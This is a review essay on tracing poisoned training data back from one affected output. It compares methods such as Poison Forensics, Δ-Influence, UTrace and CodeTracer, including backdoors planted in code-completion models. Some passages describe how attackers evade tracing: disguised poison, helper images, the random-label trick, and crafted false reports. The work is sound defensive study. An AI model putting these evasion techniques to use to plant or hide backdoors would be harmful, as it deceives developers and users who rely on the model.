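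Some attackers want to make a model worse in general. The model then gets many inputs wrong, but any one of these errors may be useless for tracing the attack. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports this problem in federated learning, where many participants train copies of a model on their own data and send only the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them. The paper's method, FLForensics, identifies participants who contributed much more to the bad output than to the model's handling of an ordinary input. When the poison damages everything, the bad input is itself an ordinary input, so the contrast disappears and the method fails to find the malicious participants. A fall in accuracy since the previous version of the model would be better evidence of such an attack than any individual error.

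There are also attacks that nobody notices. If a luggage scanner passes a dangerous bag as safe, the operator has no reason to look at it again, whereas someone will probably find out if an unknown person gains administrator access. Li and colleagues require an identified affected input, but nobody has identified the bag as one. A lack of reports is therefore weak evidence that a model is clean, particularly where mistakes have no visible consequences.

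Tracing a particular failure requires at least one affected input, and one may not be enough for attacks without a specific target. Opening an investigation or retraining the model can require less evidence.

### Telling poisoning from other errors

A user who reports a wrong output can't know whether poisoning, an ordinary mistake or an evasion attack caused it. Tracing methods can mislead if poisoning wasn't the cause. Every output, right or wrong, has influence scores, so a method that ranks training samples by them will put some at the top even if nobody has poisoned the data.

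Shan and colleagues use the opening round of their tracing method as a test for poisoning:

1. Divide the training data into two clusters according to how each sample affects the model's parameters.
2. Make a copy of the model that has "unlearned" one of the clusters. To do this, they train the copy a little further so that it gives every class the same probability on samples from that cluster, while it continues to fit the rest of the data.
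3. Pair the bad input $x_a$ with the wrong label $y_a$ and compare the loss before and after unlearning. The method prunes the cluster, meaning that it sets the cluster aside as innocent, if
$$L\big((x_a,y_a),\theta^-\big)\;\le\;L\big((x_a,y_a),\theta\big),$$
where $\theta$ stands for the original parameters and $\theta^-$ for those of the copy.
4. Do the same with the other cluster. If the method can't prune either one, treat the error as unrelated to poisoning.

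The test relies on poisoning having a concentrated cause. A model can unlearn a cluster of clean data and still make the attacker's error. In one set of BadNets attacks on CIFAR-10, the average loss on the attacker's label was 0.09, a probability of about 91%. Unlearning a clean cluster lowered the loss to 0.02, making the model slightly more confident in the wrong answer. Unlearning a poisoned cluster raised the loss to 6.91, a probability of about 0.1%.

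An ordinary mistake has no such concentrated cause. It depends on exactly where the model draws the boundary between two classes, which both halves of the training data help determine. Evasion attacks also exploit the boundary's exact position. Unlearning either half should shift the boundary and affect the error, so neither half can be ruled out as a cause.

Shan and colleagues tried the test on five datasets, four of images and one of malware. They used four evasion attacks, two that require full knowledge of the model and two that require only the ability to send it inputs and observe its outputs. They used 100 crafted inputs for each attack on each dataset, for a total of 2,000. They also tested 100 ordinary errors per dataset, or 500 in all. The test classified none of the 2,500 errors as poisoning.

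It also takes little work to repeat. The clusters and the two altered copies do not depend on the bad output, so a developer could prepare them once and reuse them to investigate any number of wrong outputs.

The 2,500 trials leave some harder cases open. If a poisoned model makes an ordinary error that the poison didn't cause, unlearning the poisoned cluster might not change the error. The method would then rule out that cluster and look for the cause in clean data. The test also cannot distinguish deliberate poison from a batch of accidental labelling mistakes, since both can cause a concentrated error.

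The opposite mistake, dismissing a real attack, is also possible. Shan and colleagues warn that the method may miss an attack if the poison is disguised so well that it ends up in both clusters. In their experiments, disguising the poison greatly weakened the attack before it did much to hide the poison. In one attack on a face-recognition model, it cut the success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, while tracing still had about 96% precision and 97% recall.

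A cleverer attacker can exploit the way the method unlearns. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, analyse an idealised backdoor whose trigger never occurs in clean data. Suppose the poisoned samples teach the model to give the attacker's label with probability $q$ when it sees the trigger, and there are $C$ classes. If the defender unlearns a share $r$ of the poison, the probability becomes

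$$q + r\left(\tfrac{1}{C} - q\right).$$

With ten classes and $q = 0.99$, unlearning practically all the poison lowers the probability of the attacker's label to 0.1 and raises the loss from 0.01 to 2.30, which is easy to see. But the attacker can give random labels to many of the triggered images, so that the model only narrowly prefers the attacker's label. The attack can still succeed with $q = 0.12$, because the other nine labels share the remaining 0.88 and may each get less than 0.12. Unlearning then raises the loss only from 2.12 to 2.30, which could be mistaken for noise.

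Rose and colleagues tried this trick on a method that unlearns each contributor's data in turn and ranks the contributors by the effect. With one malicious contributor out of ten, the method scored 0.65 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect. A ranking by gradient similarity, which doesn't use unlearning, scored above 0.99. The experiment ranked contributors, not clusters, but the poisoning test relies on the same kind of unlearning and may have the same weakness.

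FLForensics also checks for poisoning, and does so without unlearning. Jia and colleagues score each participant's influence on the bad output and on a comparison input with the same label, which can be an image of random pixels. They group participants with similar scores and keep the groups that, on average, pushed the model towards the bad output. For each remaining group, they divide its average comparison score by its average score for the bad output. If every ratio lies between 0.2 and 5, no group supported the bad output much more than it supported that label in general, and they conclude that the input behind the bad output wasn't the attacker's target.

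They tried the check on 50 attack inputs and 50 other errors. It missed two attacks and raised one false alarm. That false-alarm rate is worse than none in 2,500 errors, but this trial was much smaller and also measured missed attacks. Shan and colleagues don't separately report how many real attacks their test dismissed. The number was probably low, since each dismissal would have left nearly all the clean data under suspicion and lowered their tracing precision, which averaged at least 98.4% over 1,000 events for each attack.

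### Real attacks among many ordinary errors

Even a very good test can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service processes a million inputs and gets 5% of them wrong, for 50,000 ordinary errors. An attacker has also poisoned the model and used the backdoor ten times. The developer runs Shan and colleagues' test on every wrong output.

The test raised no false alarms in 500 trials with ordinary errors, but its true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, at the usual 95% confidence. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 500 independent trials is $(1-p)^{500}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.6%. At that rate, the 50,000 ordinary errors would produce 300 false alarms. Even if the test caught all ten attacks, only 10 of the 310 alarms, or about 3%, would be real.

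In general, if $\pi$ is the share of wrong outputs that come from poisoning, $s$ the share of these that the test catches and $f$ the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{poisoning}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{\pi s}{\pi s+(1-\pi)f}.$$

The table gives the result for several false-alarm rates, again assuming that the test catches all ten attacks.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms among 50,000 errors | Share of alarms that are real |
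|---|---|---|
| 2% (the rate observed for FLForensics) | 1,000 | 1% |
| 0.6% (the upper limit after 500 clean trials) | 300 | 3% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 17% |
| 0.02% | 10 | 50% |

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be as low as 0.02%, and confirming that rate would take about 15,000 trials without a false alarm. The 0.6% limit may be too low, because it pools five datasets. A developer whose model resembles only one of them might prefer to count just the 100 trials on that dataset, which would raise the upper limit to about 3%, or 1,500 false alarms. The true rate may still be far below any of these limits.

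The alarms are still useful. Before the test, about one wrong output in 5,000 came from the attack; afterwards, even at 0.6%, one alarm in 31 does. This justifies looking further, because little is lost if an alarm proves false. A full trace on CIFAR-10 took Shan and colleagues about 11 minutes on one graphics processor, so tracing 300 false alarms would take about 56 hours of computing, plus staff time to review the results. The same odds would be far too low to justify accusing a supplier.

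How a bad output was found can matter more than the test. Suppose staff examine only errors with serious consequences, such as unexplained administrator access, and are left with 100 wrong outputs, five of which come from the attack. A false-alarm rate of 0.6% would give less than one false alarm among the other 95, so about 90% of the alarms would be real. But this selection misses the other five wrong outputs the attack caused. Serious errors are also not a random sample of all errors, so the false-alarm rate that researchers measured on randomly chosen test images may not hold for them.

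Requiring stronger evidence before naming anyone also reduces false alarms. UTrace, developed by Rose and colleagues, is for organisations that train a model together without sharing their data. It scores each contributor's responsibility for an error and flags those above a threshold. To set the threshold, the researchers trained clean models, calculated scores for those models' ordinary errors, and chose a value that gave a false-positive rate of 0.1% on these errors.

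With one malicious contributor out of ten, UTrace identified that contributor in 99.8% of BadNets trials but only 50% of Witches' Brew trials. When four contributors shared the Witches' Brew poison, it identified none of them. Still, the top-ranked contributor was malicious in every Witches' Brew trial. An investigator could reasonably use such a ranking to decide whose data to inspect, even when no score is high enough for an accusation.

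### False reports

All these calculations assume that whoever reports a wrong output is honest. Rose and colleagues state this assumption and mention two ways it could fail. A malicious user might overwhelm the tracing service with reports, or design a report to incriminate an innocent contributor. Jia and colleagues leave deliberately crafted reports to future work. Shan and colleagues assume that the defender has the exact input and wrong output.

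Flooding the service with reports is a practical danger when each trace is slow. UTrace runs under encryption so that nobody sees the contributors' data, which slows it down. In a simulation of servers communicating over long distances, with protection against servers that actively cheat, one trace took about 370 minutes. At that rate, four reports would keep the service busy for a day. A quick preliminary test and a limit on reports per user would help.

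A developer can guard against an invented output by running the same version of the model on the reported input. If users can't see the model, the service can instead issue a cryptographic commitment with each answer, which is a record that neither side can alter later. Rose and colleagues suggest adding such commitments to their system. A commitment can prove that the model gave a certain output for a certain input, but not that the output was wrong.

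A dishonest reporter could exploit this gap without falsifying anything in the record. Suppose one honest supplier provided most of the pictures of a rare bird. The reporter submits another picture of the bird, which the model classifies correctly, and claims the answer is wrong. Tracing would lead to the supplier's pictures, which did cause the output. The developer therefore needs to establish the correct answer independently before counting a tracing result against a supplier.

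Honest suppliers can come under suspicion even when the report is true. Jia and colleagues tested the tracing method of Shan and colleagues on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10, in which some classes had many more images than others. They put a trigger on 10% of about 20,400 images and chose a class with many images as the target. The method found all the poisoned images but also flagged 18.9% of the clean ones. It therefore flagged roughly 3,500 clean images and 2,000 poisoned ones, so only about 37% of the flagged images were poisoned. Someone who wanted to harm a supplier might therefore report an error involving a label for which that supplier had provided a lot of data. An adapted version of FLForensics flagged only 0.8% of the clean images, because it uses a comparison input to identify samples that support the label in general.

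A skilled enough reporter could craft an input that imitates the effects of poisoning. The input would have to keep its wrong label when the model unlearns one cluster and lose it when the model unlearns the other. The 2,000 evasion trials don't show how hard this is, because they used standard attacks with default settings, which weren't designed to fool the test. Until someone has studied such reports, a developer has good reason to treat a stranger's report as grounds for running the test, and to look for the same failure in its own logs or experiments before blaming anyone.

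## Tracing poisoned training data from one affected input

Once a developer has good reason to think that poisoning caused a wrong output, the next step is to find the training data responsible. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) rules out large groups of clean data until only the poison is left. Δ-Influence (Li and colleagues) scores each training sample separately and flags those whose scores drop when the defender alters the affected input. Both methods start from one affected input and need the trained model and the whole training set.

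### How Poison Forensics clears innocent data

One poisoned sample has little effect on its own, so Poison Forensics tests whole groups. Testing every possible group would take far too long, so the method first has to divide the data in a way that tends to keep poisoned and clean samples apart. It does this by turning each training sample $x$ into a vector:

$$v(x) = \nabla_\theta\,\ell\big(F(x), \text{NULL}\big)$$

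$F$ is the trained model, $\ell$ is the loss and $\theta$ is the parameters of the final layer only. NULL is an artificial label that gives every class the same probability, as if the model had learned nothing about the sample. Apart from its sign, $v(x)$ is the direction in which the final layer would move if the model began to forget $x$. Shan and colleagues expect this direction to differ between poisoned and clean data, because forgetting poison should move the model towards a state in which the attack fails, while forgetting clean data should move it back towards its random state before training.

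In a standard network, one can work out this gradient by hand. If $h(x)$ is the representation that enters the final layer, $p(x)$ is the list of output probabilities and $C$ is the number of classes, the gradient for the layer's weights is

$$v(x) = \big(p(x) - \tfrac{1}{C}\big)\,h(x)^{\top}.$$

The mapping doesn't use the sample's own label, so it doesn't depend on the attacker having used false labels. It can't separate two samples with identical representations, but it can enlarge a small difference between representations.

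The search then runs in rounds, the first of which is the test for poisoning described in the previous section:

1. Split the samples still under suspicion into two clusters with k-means.
2. Take one cluster, $D_1$, and fine-tune a copy of the model to forget it while still fitting the rest of the full training set $D$:
$$\min_\theta\;\sum_{x\in D_1}\ell\big(F(x),\text{NULL}\big)\;+\sum_{(x,y)\in D\setminus D_1}\ell\big(F(x),y\big)$$
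3. Clear the cluster if forgetting it has not raised the loss on the attacker's label.
4. Do the same for the other cluster if the first one fails the test, and start another round with the samples that remain. Stop when neither cluster passes, and report everything that is left as poison.

For BadNets on CIFAR-10, where forgetting a poisoned cluster raised the loss from 0.09 to 6.91, the search took 3.2 rounds on average.

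Tracing a clean-label attack called Bullseye Polytope took 10.7 rounds. The attack surrounds the target's representation with those of poisoned images, so the poisoned images fall in the gaps between groups of clean ones. The loss test still clearly distinguished poisoned clusters from innocent ones. The loss was originally 0.61. It fell to 0.39 without an innocent cluster and rose to 8.81 without a poisoned one.

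Shan and colleagues support the test with a proof about idealised models that fit their training distributions perfectly. If removing some data lowers the loss on the attacker's inputs, the remaining data must contain at least as high a proportion of poison as before. This explains why the loss can fall when the model forgets clean data, but it doesn't prove that a cleared cluster contains no poison. In the 2021 version of their paper, they claimed that such a cluster held none of the poison needed for the attack, but in the 2022 version they claimed only that it is less responsible than the rest.

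The method therefore depends on the clustering to keep the poisoned samples together. The 2022 paper reports that cleared clusters always contained only clean data in practice. That can't be strictly true, because any poisoned samples missing from the final list must have been removed with a cleared cluster.

### Precision, recall and running time

The table gives results for nine combinations of attack and dataset. Each row averages the results for 1,000 affected inputs, which the researchers traced one at a time. Trojan is a stronger version of BadNets with a computed trigger. The trigger in the eyeglasses attack is a real pair of glasses that people wore in the photographs. The malware attack disguises harmful programs by changing some of their measured features.

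| Attack and data | Share poisoned | Precision | Recall | Minutes per trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11 |
| BadNets, ImageNet | 10% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 143 |
| Trojan, faces | 10% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 209 |
| Eyeglasses, faces | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2 |
| Bullseye Polytope, CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19 |
| Bullseye Polytope, ImageNet | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202 |
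| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21 |
| Witches' Brew, ImageNet | 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194 |
| Malware backdoor | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 58 |

The times are for one graphics processor. Most of the computation is clustering, which can be split across several machines. With five machines, the 209-minute trace took about 50 minutes. For large models, the researchers also kept only a random 1% of the entries in each vector. On ImageNet, keeping anything from 0.1% to 10% made almost no difference to precision or recall.

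Even at this precision, the list can include many clean samples when the attack is large. An attacker who poisons 10% of ImageNet alters about 128,000 images. With 99.1% precision and recall, the method would list about 1,150 clean images along with the poison. Shan and colleagues want a person to confirm the result before anyone makes a lasting decision about blame.

The method also works across a wide range of poisoning rates. Shan and colleagues tested BadNets on CIFAR-10 with 50 to 25,000 poisoned images. Precision stayed at or above 98.7% and recall at or above 97.6%. The largest attack poisoned half the dataset, the most the method allows for.

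The method also worked when one model contained up to four attacks with different triggers and target labels. Precision stayed above 98.8% and recall above 96.6% for the attack behind the affected input. But the method searches only for the poison that caused that input's output, so a developer who removes it and retrains may leave the other attacks in place.

The poisoned samples it misses seem to be mostly weak. In the eyeglasses attack, removing the missed samples and rerunning the attack lowered the poison success rate by 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.02 points for removing the same number of poisoned samples at random. For Bullseye Polytope, allowing the attacker to make larger changes to the images made the attack stronger and raised recall from 94.9% to 99.4%. Missing weak samples matters little for repair, but a contributor who supplied only such samples could escape notice.

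Shan and colleagues also tested whether existing detectors could find the poisoned training data after an attack. They could for BadNets on CIFAR-10, where the trigger is so simple that the affected input adds little. Spectral signatures reached 95.3% precision and 92.4% recall, and a search based on the trigger recovered by Neural Cleanse reached 98.7% precision and 96.6% recall.

The same detectors did much worse on harder attacks. Spectral signatures had 43.2% precision on the eyeglasses attack and 2.1% on the malware attack, and Neural Cleanse found no trigger in either case. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, two detectors that flag unusual representations had about 50% precision and found roughly half of the poisoned examples. The researchers' comparison of this to random guessing is too harsh, because a randomly chosen list would have had about 1% precision.

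### Attackers who try to avoid being traced

An attacker who expects an investigation can design the poison to confuse the clustering. Shan and colleagues tested several such designs, assuming an unusually strong attacker who could read all the training data and knew exactly how the tracing worked. Disguising poison as clean data mostly weakened the attack, as the previous section described.

Adding helper images had a similar effect. These images don't carry out the attack but fill the space between the poisoned and clean clusters. For the Trojan attack on face recognition, 1,000 helper images cut the success rate from 99.8% to 64.3%, and 10,000 cut it to 21.0%. Tracing still had 94.1% precision and 98.7% recall with 10,000 helper images. Ten helper images were enough to cut the success rate of the Bullseye Polytope attack from 86.1% to 13.1%.

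Splitting the poison into two groups weakened the attack much less. In the Trojan attack, the poison success rate stayed above 97%, but precision never fell below 97.3%. The researchers couldn't push the two groups far enough apart, probably because both taught the model to respond to the same trigger with the same label. An input with two separate triggers for one label didn't help the attacker either, since the method placed both sets of poison in the same cluster.

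They also tested the targeted contamination attack, whose trigger works only on certain images. The attack makes poisoned and clean images hard to tell apart by their representations, but precision and recall fell by less than four points. Some difference presumably remained, and the mapping enlarged it.

According to the 2022 paper's overview, no countermeasure lowered precision or recall by as much as 4%, but the 10,000 helper images lowered precision by 5.7 points. The loss is small either way. It matters more that most of the trials targeted the clustering, and none included the random-label trick of Rose and colleagues, which targets the loss test.

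### How Δ-Influence works

Δ-Influence starts from ordinary influence scores, which are poor at separating poison from clean data. Li and colleagues calculate them with EK-FAC, which approximates the inverse Hessian with little enough computation to be used on deep networks. When they flagged samples by high score alone for the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, they caught all 500 poisoned images but also flagged about 16,700 clean ones. Some of these clean images may have scored high because they support the attacker's label legitimately. If that label is "airliner", for example, real pictures of airliners also make the model more likely to predict it.

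Li and colleagues therefore look at how each score changes when they alter the affected input. They pair it with a random label in place of the attacker's and apply a standard image change, such as a rotation, a blur or a shift in colour. They do this several times and recalculate all the scores each time. If $z_{\text{te}}$ is the affected input with its wrong label, and $g_j(z_{\text{te}})$ is the $j$-th altered version, the change for training sample $i$ is

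$$\Delta(i,j)=\text{Infl}\big(z_i,\,g_j(z_{\text{te}})\big)-\text{Infl}\big(z_i,\,z_{\text{te}}\big),$$

where a high value of Infl means that the sample supported the output.

The model learned one link from the poisoned samples, between the trigger and the attacker's label. Once the defender changes the label and disturbs the image, those samples no longer support the output, so their scores drop. Li and colleagues call this influence collapse. The scores of clean samples usually change less and may go up or down.

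A clean sample can still have a large drop under one transformation by chance, so the method requires a drop under nearly all of them. With $n_b$ transformations, it flags sample $i$ if

$$\#\{\,j : \Delta(i,j) < \tau\,\}\;\ge\; n_b - n_{\text{tol}}.$$

The threshold $\tau$ determines how large a drop must be to count, and $n_{\text{tol}}$ is the number of exceptions the defender allows.

Suppose the defender applies ten transformations and flags any sample whose score falls in at least nine of them. If a clean sample's score were equally likely to rise or fall each time, and the results were independent, the chance of flagging it would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1.1%. Among 49,500 clean images, that would produce about 530 false alarms. But the results are not independent, because every transformation alters the same image and replaces the same label. Clean images of the attacker's class may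 lose influence each time, as the poison does.

Recalculating the scores for the whole training set takes a reasonable amount of time. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, detecting Witches' Brew poisoning took about half an hour on one high-end GPU.

### Changing the label and changing the image

Li and colleagues ran the method with only the label changes and then with only the image changes to see which matters more. Each entry in the table gives precision followed by recall.

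| Attack and data | Label only | Image only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency trigger, CIFAR-10 | 6.3% / 100% | 28.9% / 26.4% | 13.3% / 100% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 1.2% / 24.2% | 2.7% / 13.2% | 3.3% / 19.4% |
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 4.0% / 97.5% | 14.4% / 68.9% | 17.6% / 99.1% |
| Frequency trigger, CIFAR-100 | 1.1% / 100% | 0.6% / 62.4% | 2.9% / 100% |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-100 | 0.8% / 73.6% | 0.3% / 40.8% | 2.1% / 62.4% |
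| BadNets, CIFAR-100 | 3.1% / 99.1% | 7.6% / 50.6% | 37.3% / 96.9% |

Label changes identify most of the poisoned data but also flag too much clean data. For the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, the method flagged about 7,900 images using label changes alone, including all 500 poisoned ones. Using image changes alone, it flagged only about 460 images and caught just 132 of the 500. With both, it still caught all 500 but flagged about half as many images as with label changes alone.

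Li and colleagues conclude that label changes are needed to find the poison and that image changes reduce false alarms. The results support using both, since adding image changes to label changes improved precision in all six cases. But image changes alone were less precise than label changes alone for the frequency trigger and Witches' Brew on CIFAR-100.

### Δ-Influence against five other methods

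After tracing each attack from one affected input, Li and colleagues retrained the model without the flagged data. The poison success rate fell below 5% in all six cases. The next best methods, activation clustering and plain EK-FAC scores, achieved this in three cases. Spectral signatures, Zeng and colleagues' frequency detector, and TRAK (another way of estimating influence) did so in fewer than three.

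The attacks disappeared even though most of the flagged images were clean. At 13.3% precision and full recall, catching all 500 poisoned images means flagging about 3,760 images, about 3,260 of them clean. The next table gives the equivalent counts for the other precision and recall figures. The counts are approximate because the published percentages are averages over three runs.

| Attack and data | Poisoned images | Poisoned images found | Clean images flagged |
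|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency trigger, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 500 | 3,260 |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 97 | 2,840 |
| BadNets, CIFAR-10 | 500 | 496 | 2,320 |
| Frequency trigger, CIFAR-100 | 125 | 125 | 4,190 |
| Witches' Brew, CIFAR-100 | 125 | 78 | 3,640 |
| BadNets, CIFAR-100 | 350 | 339 | 570 |

Losing 3,260 of the 49,500 clean images is tolerable for a repair, but a list on which 87% of the images are clean is very weak evidence against suppliers. The list could still help an investigator decide where to look, because about one in eight of its images is poisoned, compared with one in a hundred in the whole dataset.

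Several of the other methods flagged far more. For the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, spectral signatures flagged about 34,000 of the 50,000 training images, and activation clustering flagged about 22,500. Removing that much data would probably damage the model badly.

Plain EK-FAC is the fairest comparison for Δ-Influence because both use the same influence calculation and the same affected input. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and the frequency detector don't use the affected input, so comparing Δ-Influence with them partly measures the value of this extra evidence. On Imagenette, one affected input was enough for both EK-FAC and Δ-Influence to remove a BadNets attack. But Δ-Influence had higher precision than EK-FAC (49.0% vs. 22.1%), and its retrained model was more accurate on clean images (79.7% vs. 68.7%).

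Δ-Influence did not have the highest precision in every test, although Li and colleagues state that it consistently did. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, the frequency detector had 10.2% precision and 93.6% recall, while Δ-Influence had 3.3% and 19.4%. Across all thresholds, Δ-Influence ranked the samples worse than chance on this attack, scoring 0.38 where random order gives 0.5. Retraining without the images it flagged still removed the attack, because the few poisoned images it found were the ones the attack depended on.

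### The evidence needed to set the thresholds

The results depend on good values for $\tau$ and $n_{\text{tol}}$. Li and colleagues tried every combination of five values of $\tau$ (0, −1, −5, −10 and −100) and four of $n_{\text{tol}}$ (0, 1, 2 and 3), and used a small validation set to choose the one that best balanced detection accuracy and false alarms. Measuring detection accuracy or false alarms requires knowing which samples are poisoned.

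The researchers knew this because they had planted the poison themselves. A developer with one affected input and no known poisoned samples couldn't tune the method in the same way. Δ-Influence therefore needs no prior knowledge of the attack for its scoring, but the researchers used such knowledge to choose its settings. They tuned the competing methods too, so the comparison may still be fair, but all the results could be better than a real defender would get.

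Li and colleagues found that a threshold of 0 was generally effective and that one exception was best in most cases, so a defender could start with these values. They don't report how well the method works when a defender uses these values every time, which would be the most useful test for someone with no known poison.

A developer could instead plant a practice attack in a copy of the training set, tune the method on it and use the same settings for the real investigation. This would work only if the two attacks affected influence scores in similar ways. The developer could also try several settings, retrain the model after each and check whether it now gives the correct output for the affected input. This doesn't require known poisoned examples, but each check requires a full training run, and a correct output for one input doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone.

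Poison Forensics has no threshold to tune on known poison, because its test depends on whether the loss rises or falls. The defender still has to choose settings for clustering and fine-tuning, but Shan and colleagues did not adjust these to the attack.

### Why the two precision figures do not give a ranking

Poison Forensics had at least 98.4% precision in its main tests, while Δ-Influence never exceeded 37.3% on the CIFAR datasets. Precision depends heavily on how much of the training data is poisoned, so this gap doesn't show that Poison Forensics is several times better. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, Δ-Influence caught 99.1% of the 500 poisoned images and flagged about 4.7% of the clean ones, for a precision of 17.6%. At the same two rates, precision would be about 70% with 5,000 poisoned images, the number in Shan and colleagues' main BadNets test.

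However, the amount of poison can't explain the whole difference. In the 2021 version of their paper, Shan and colleagues tested BadNets on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images. Poison Forensics had 99.8% precision and 98.2% recall, so it found about 491 of them and flagged only one clean image. With 500 poisoned images, Δ-Influence flagged about 2,320 clean ones. For Witches' Brew, both teams poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10, and the gap in precision was even larger, with 99.7% for Poison Forensics and 3.3% for Δ-Influence.

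These results suggest that Poison Forensics is more precise, perhaps by a wide margin, but the two teams used different networks and different BadNets triggers. Such choices can matter a lot. Both teams also tested spectral signatures against BadNets on CIFAR-10, and its precision was 95.3% in the experiments of Shan and colleagues but 3.6% in those of Li and colleagues. Some of this gap must come from the poisoning rate, which was ten times higher in Shan and colleagues' experiments, and some probably comes from the settings.

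Ranking the two methods reliably would require running both on the same poisoned models, but Li and colleagues did not include Poison Forensics among their five comparisons. The two papers also measure success differently. Shan and colleagues report how accurately their method identifies poison, but not whether retraining without the flagged data removes the attack. Li and colleagues report both and emphasise the retraining result.

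### Tests by other researchers

The independent evidence on Poison Forensics, from 2024, is less favourable than its designers' results. Jia and colleagues found that it flagged 18.9% of clean images on an unbalanced version of CIFAR-10. They also found that Hammoudeh and Lowd's influence method, which compares only the directions of gradients, performed worse on unbalanced data. Companies' training sets are often unbalanced, so this weakness could be common in practice.

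Rose and colleagues tested a related method that unlearns each contributor's data, and their own gradient-based method. Both methods were less effective against Witches' Brew and against Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor, than against attacks that use false labels. Shan and colleagues found only a slight drop in recall on clean-label attacks, but they searched for individual samples rather than ranking contributors.

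No independent test of Δ-Influence seems to have appeared by October 2026. A test on unbalanced data would be especially useful, since the method's false alarms may include many clean images of the attacker's class.

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a small set of training images that an expert has confirmed as either poisoned or clean, and never uses an affected input. It trains a network on a separate dataset to place similar images close together, then compares each unchecked image with the confirmed ones. An image that mostly resembles confirmed poison gets a high poison score.

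On CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of clean-label attacks without a trigger, including Witches' Brew. It discarded fewer than 1,000 images, or less than 2% of the training data, so its precision was at least 48%. Li and colleagues had found that starting from one known poisoned sample was unreliable for Witches' Brew, but they used the sample to calculate influence scores. SAGE may have done better because it compares the images directly and also uses confirmed clean examples.

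The first poisoned images are hard to find. Han and colleagues cite a study in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of poisoned images with small changes and correct labels. To narrow the search, a developer could run Δ-Influence on an affected input and send part of the resulting list to an expert. For the frequency trigger on CIFAR-10, the expert would have to examine about eight images on average for each poisoned one, instead of a hundred. The confirmed images could then serve as SAGE's starting set, although nobody appears to have tested this combination.

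## Tracing from one report in language models, retrieval systems and federated learning

Poison Forensics and Δ-Influence assume that one organisation holds both the model and all its training data. Many systems don't work like this. A company that adapts a language model may have millions of training files and no saved gradients. A chatbot may take its answers from a database it wasn't trained on. When several organisations train a model together, whoever runs the training may not be allowed to see the data. An investigation of any of these systems can still start from one reported failure, but it needs different records.

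### Code completion models

A code completion model suggests the next lines of a program as a programmer types. Companies often make one by fine-tuning an existing language model, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. If they collect this dataset from public code repositories, an attacker can publish a repository containing poisoned code and make it look popular. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026) describes CodeTracer, a method for tracing a malicious suggestion back to files in the fine-tuning data.

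The report consists of the prompt, which is the code typed so far, and the model's malicious completion. In one example, the prompt is the start of a function that displays a web page, with a comment asking for the secure method. The poisoned model adds code that loads jinja2, a library for building web pages, under another name and builds the page without neutralising commands hidden in the input. An outsider might then be able to run their own code on the website.

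CodeTracer needs the fine-tuning files but no gradients, and it doesn't use the poisoned model. It has three steps:

1. A general-purpose language model, by default GPT-4.1, reads the report and writes a "fingerprint" of the unsafe behaviour. This includes the type of flaw, a standard form of the code, an explanation of the danger, disguises an attacker might use, and the malicious snippet itself.
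2. A smaller model converts the snippet and every function in the training files into vectors. Each file gets the score of its most similar function,
$$H(c,d)=\max_{i}\ \text{sim}\big(f(c),f(d_i)\big),$$
where $c$ is the snippet, $d_i$ is the $i$-th function in file $d$, $f$ is the smaller model, and sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the highest scores.
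3. GPT-4.1 compares each of these files with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

Scoring a file by its best function matters because the malicious code may be only a few lines in a long file, and a vector for the whole file would mostly describe the harmless code.

The researchers mixed 80,000 clean Python files with 20 poisoned ones. One attack, TrojanPuzzle, used 140 because it makes seven variants of each poisoned file. They tried eight attacks with each of three flaws: the unsafe web page, a connection that doesn't check the other server's identity, and a program that accepts connections from any network. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files. The poison success rate was between 17% and 89% before tracing, and removing the flagged files reduced it to 3% or less. A trace took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

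The paper's reported false positive rate of 0.00 is rounded. CodeTracer flagged 25 to 72 clean files in each test, and most tests had only 20 poisoned files, so precision was about 22% to 44%. The exception was TrojanPuzzle, which had more poisoned files and a precision of 72% to 83%. Removing 72 clean files out of 80,000 would hardly affect a repair, but outside the TrojanPuzzle tests, a contributor whose file was flagged would more likely than not be innocent.

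Some of the clean files probably contain the same insecure code because a programmer wrote it by mistake. CodeTracer can't distinguish these files from poisoned ones, since it searches for files that resemble the bad output and doesn't test whether they influenced the model. It would flag a matching file even if the company had left that file out of training.

Resemblance also makes it hard to separate attackers who plant the same flaw. In one experiment, the researchers put poison from four attacks in the same dataset and treated one attack as the cause of the bad completion. CodeTracer missed at most 2% of that attack's files, again with a false positive rate of 0.00, and the researchers concluded that it identified the true source precisely. But if each attack used the usual 20 files, the false positive rate would still round to 0.00 even if CodeTracer flagged all 60 files from the other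 three. All four attacks plant the same jinja2 flaw, and the fingerprint is designed to match a flaw however it is disguised, so CodeTracer may well have flagged the files from every attack, which would help with repair but wouldn't show which attacker was responsible.

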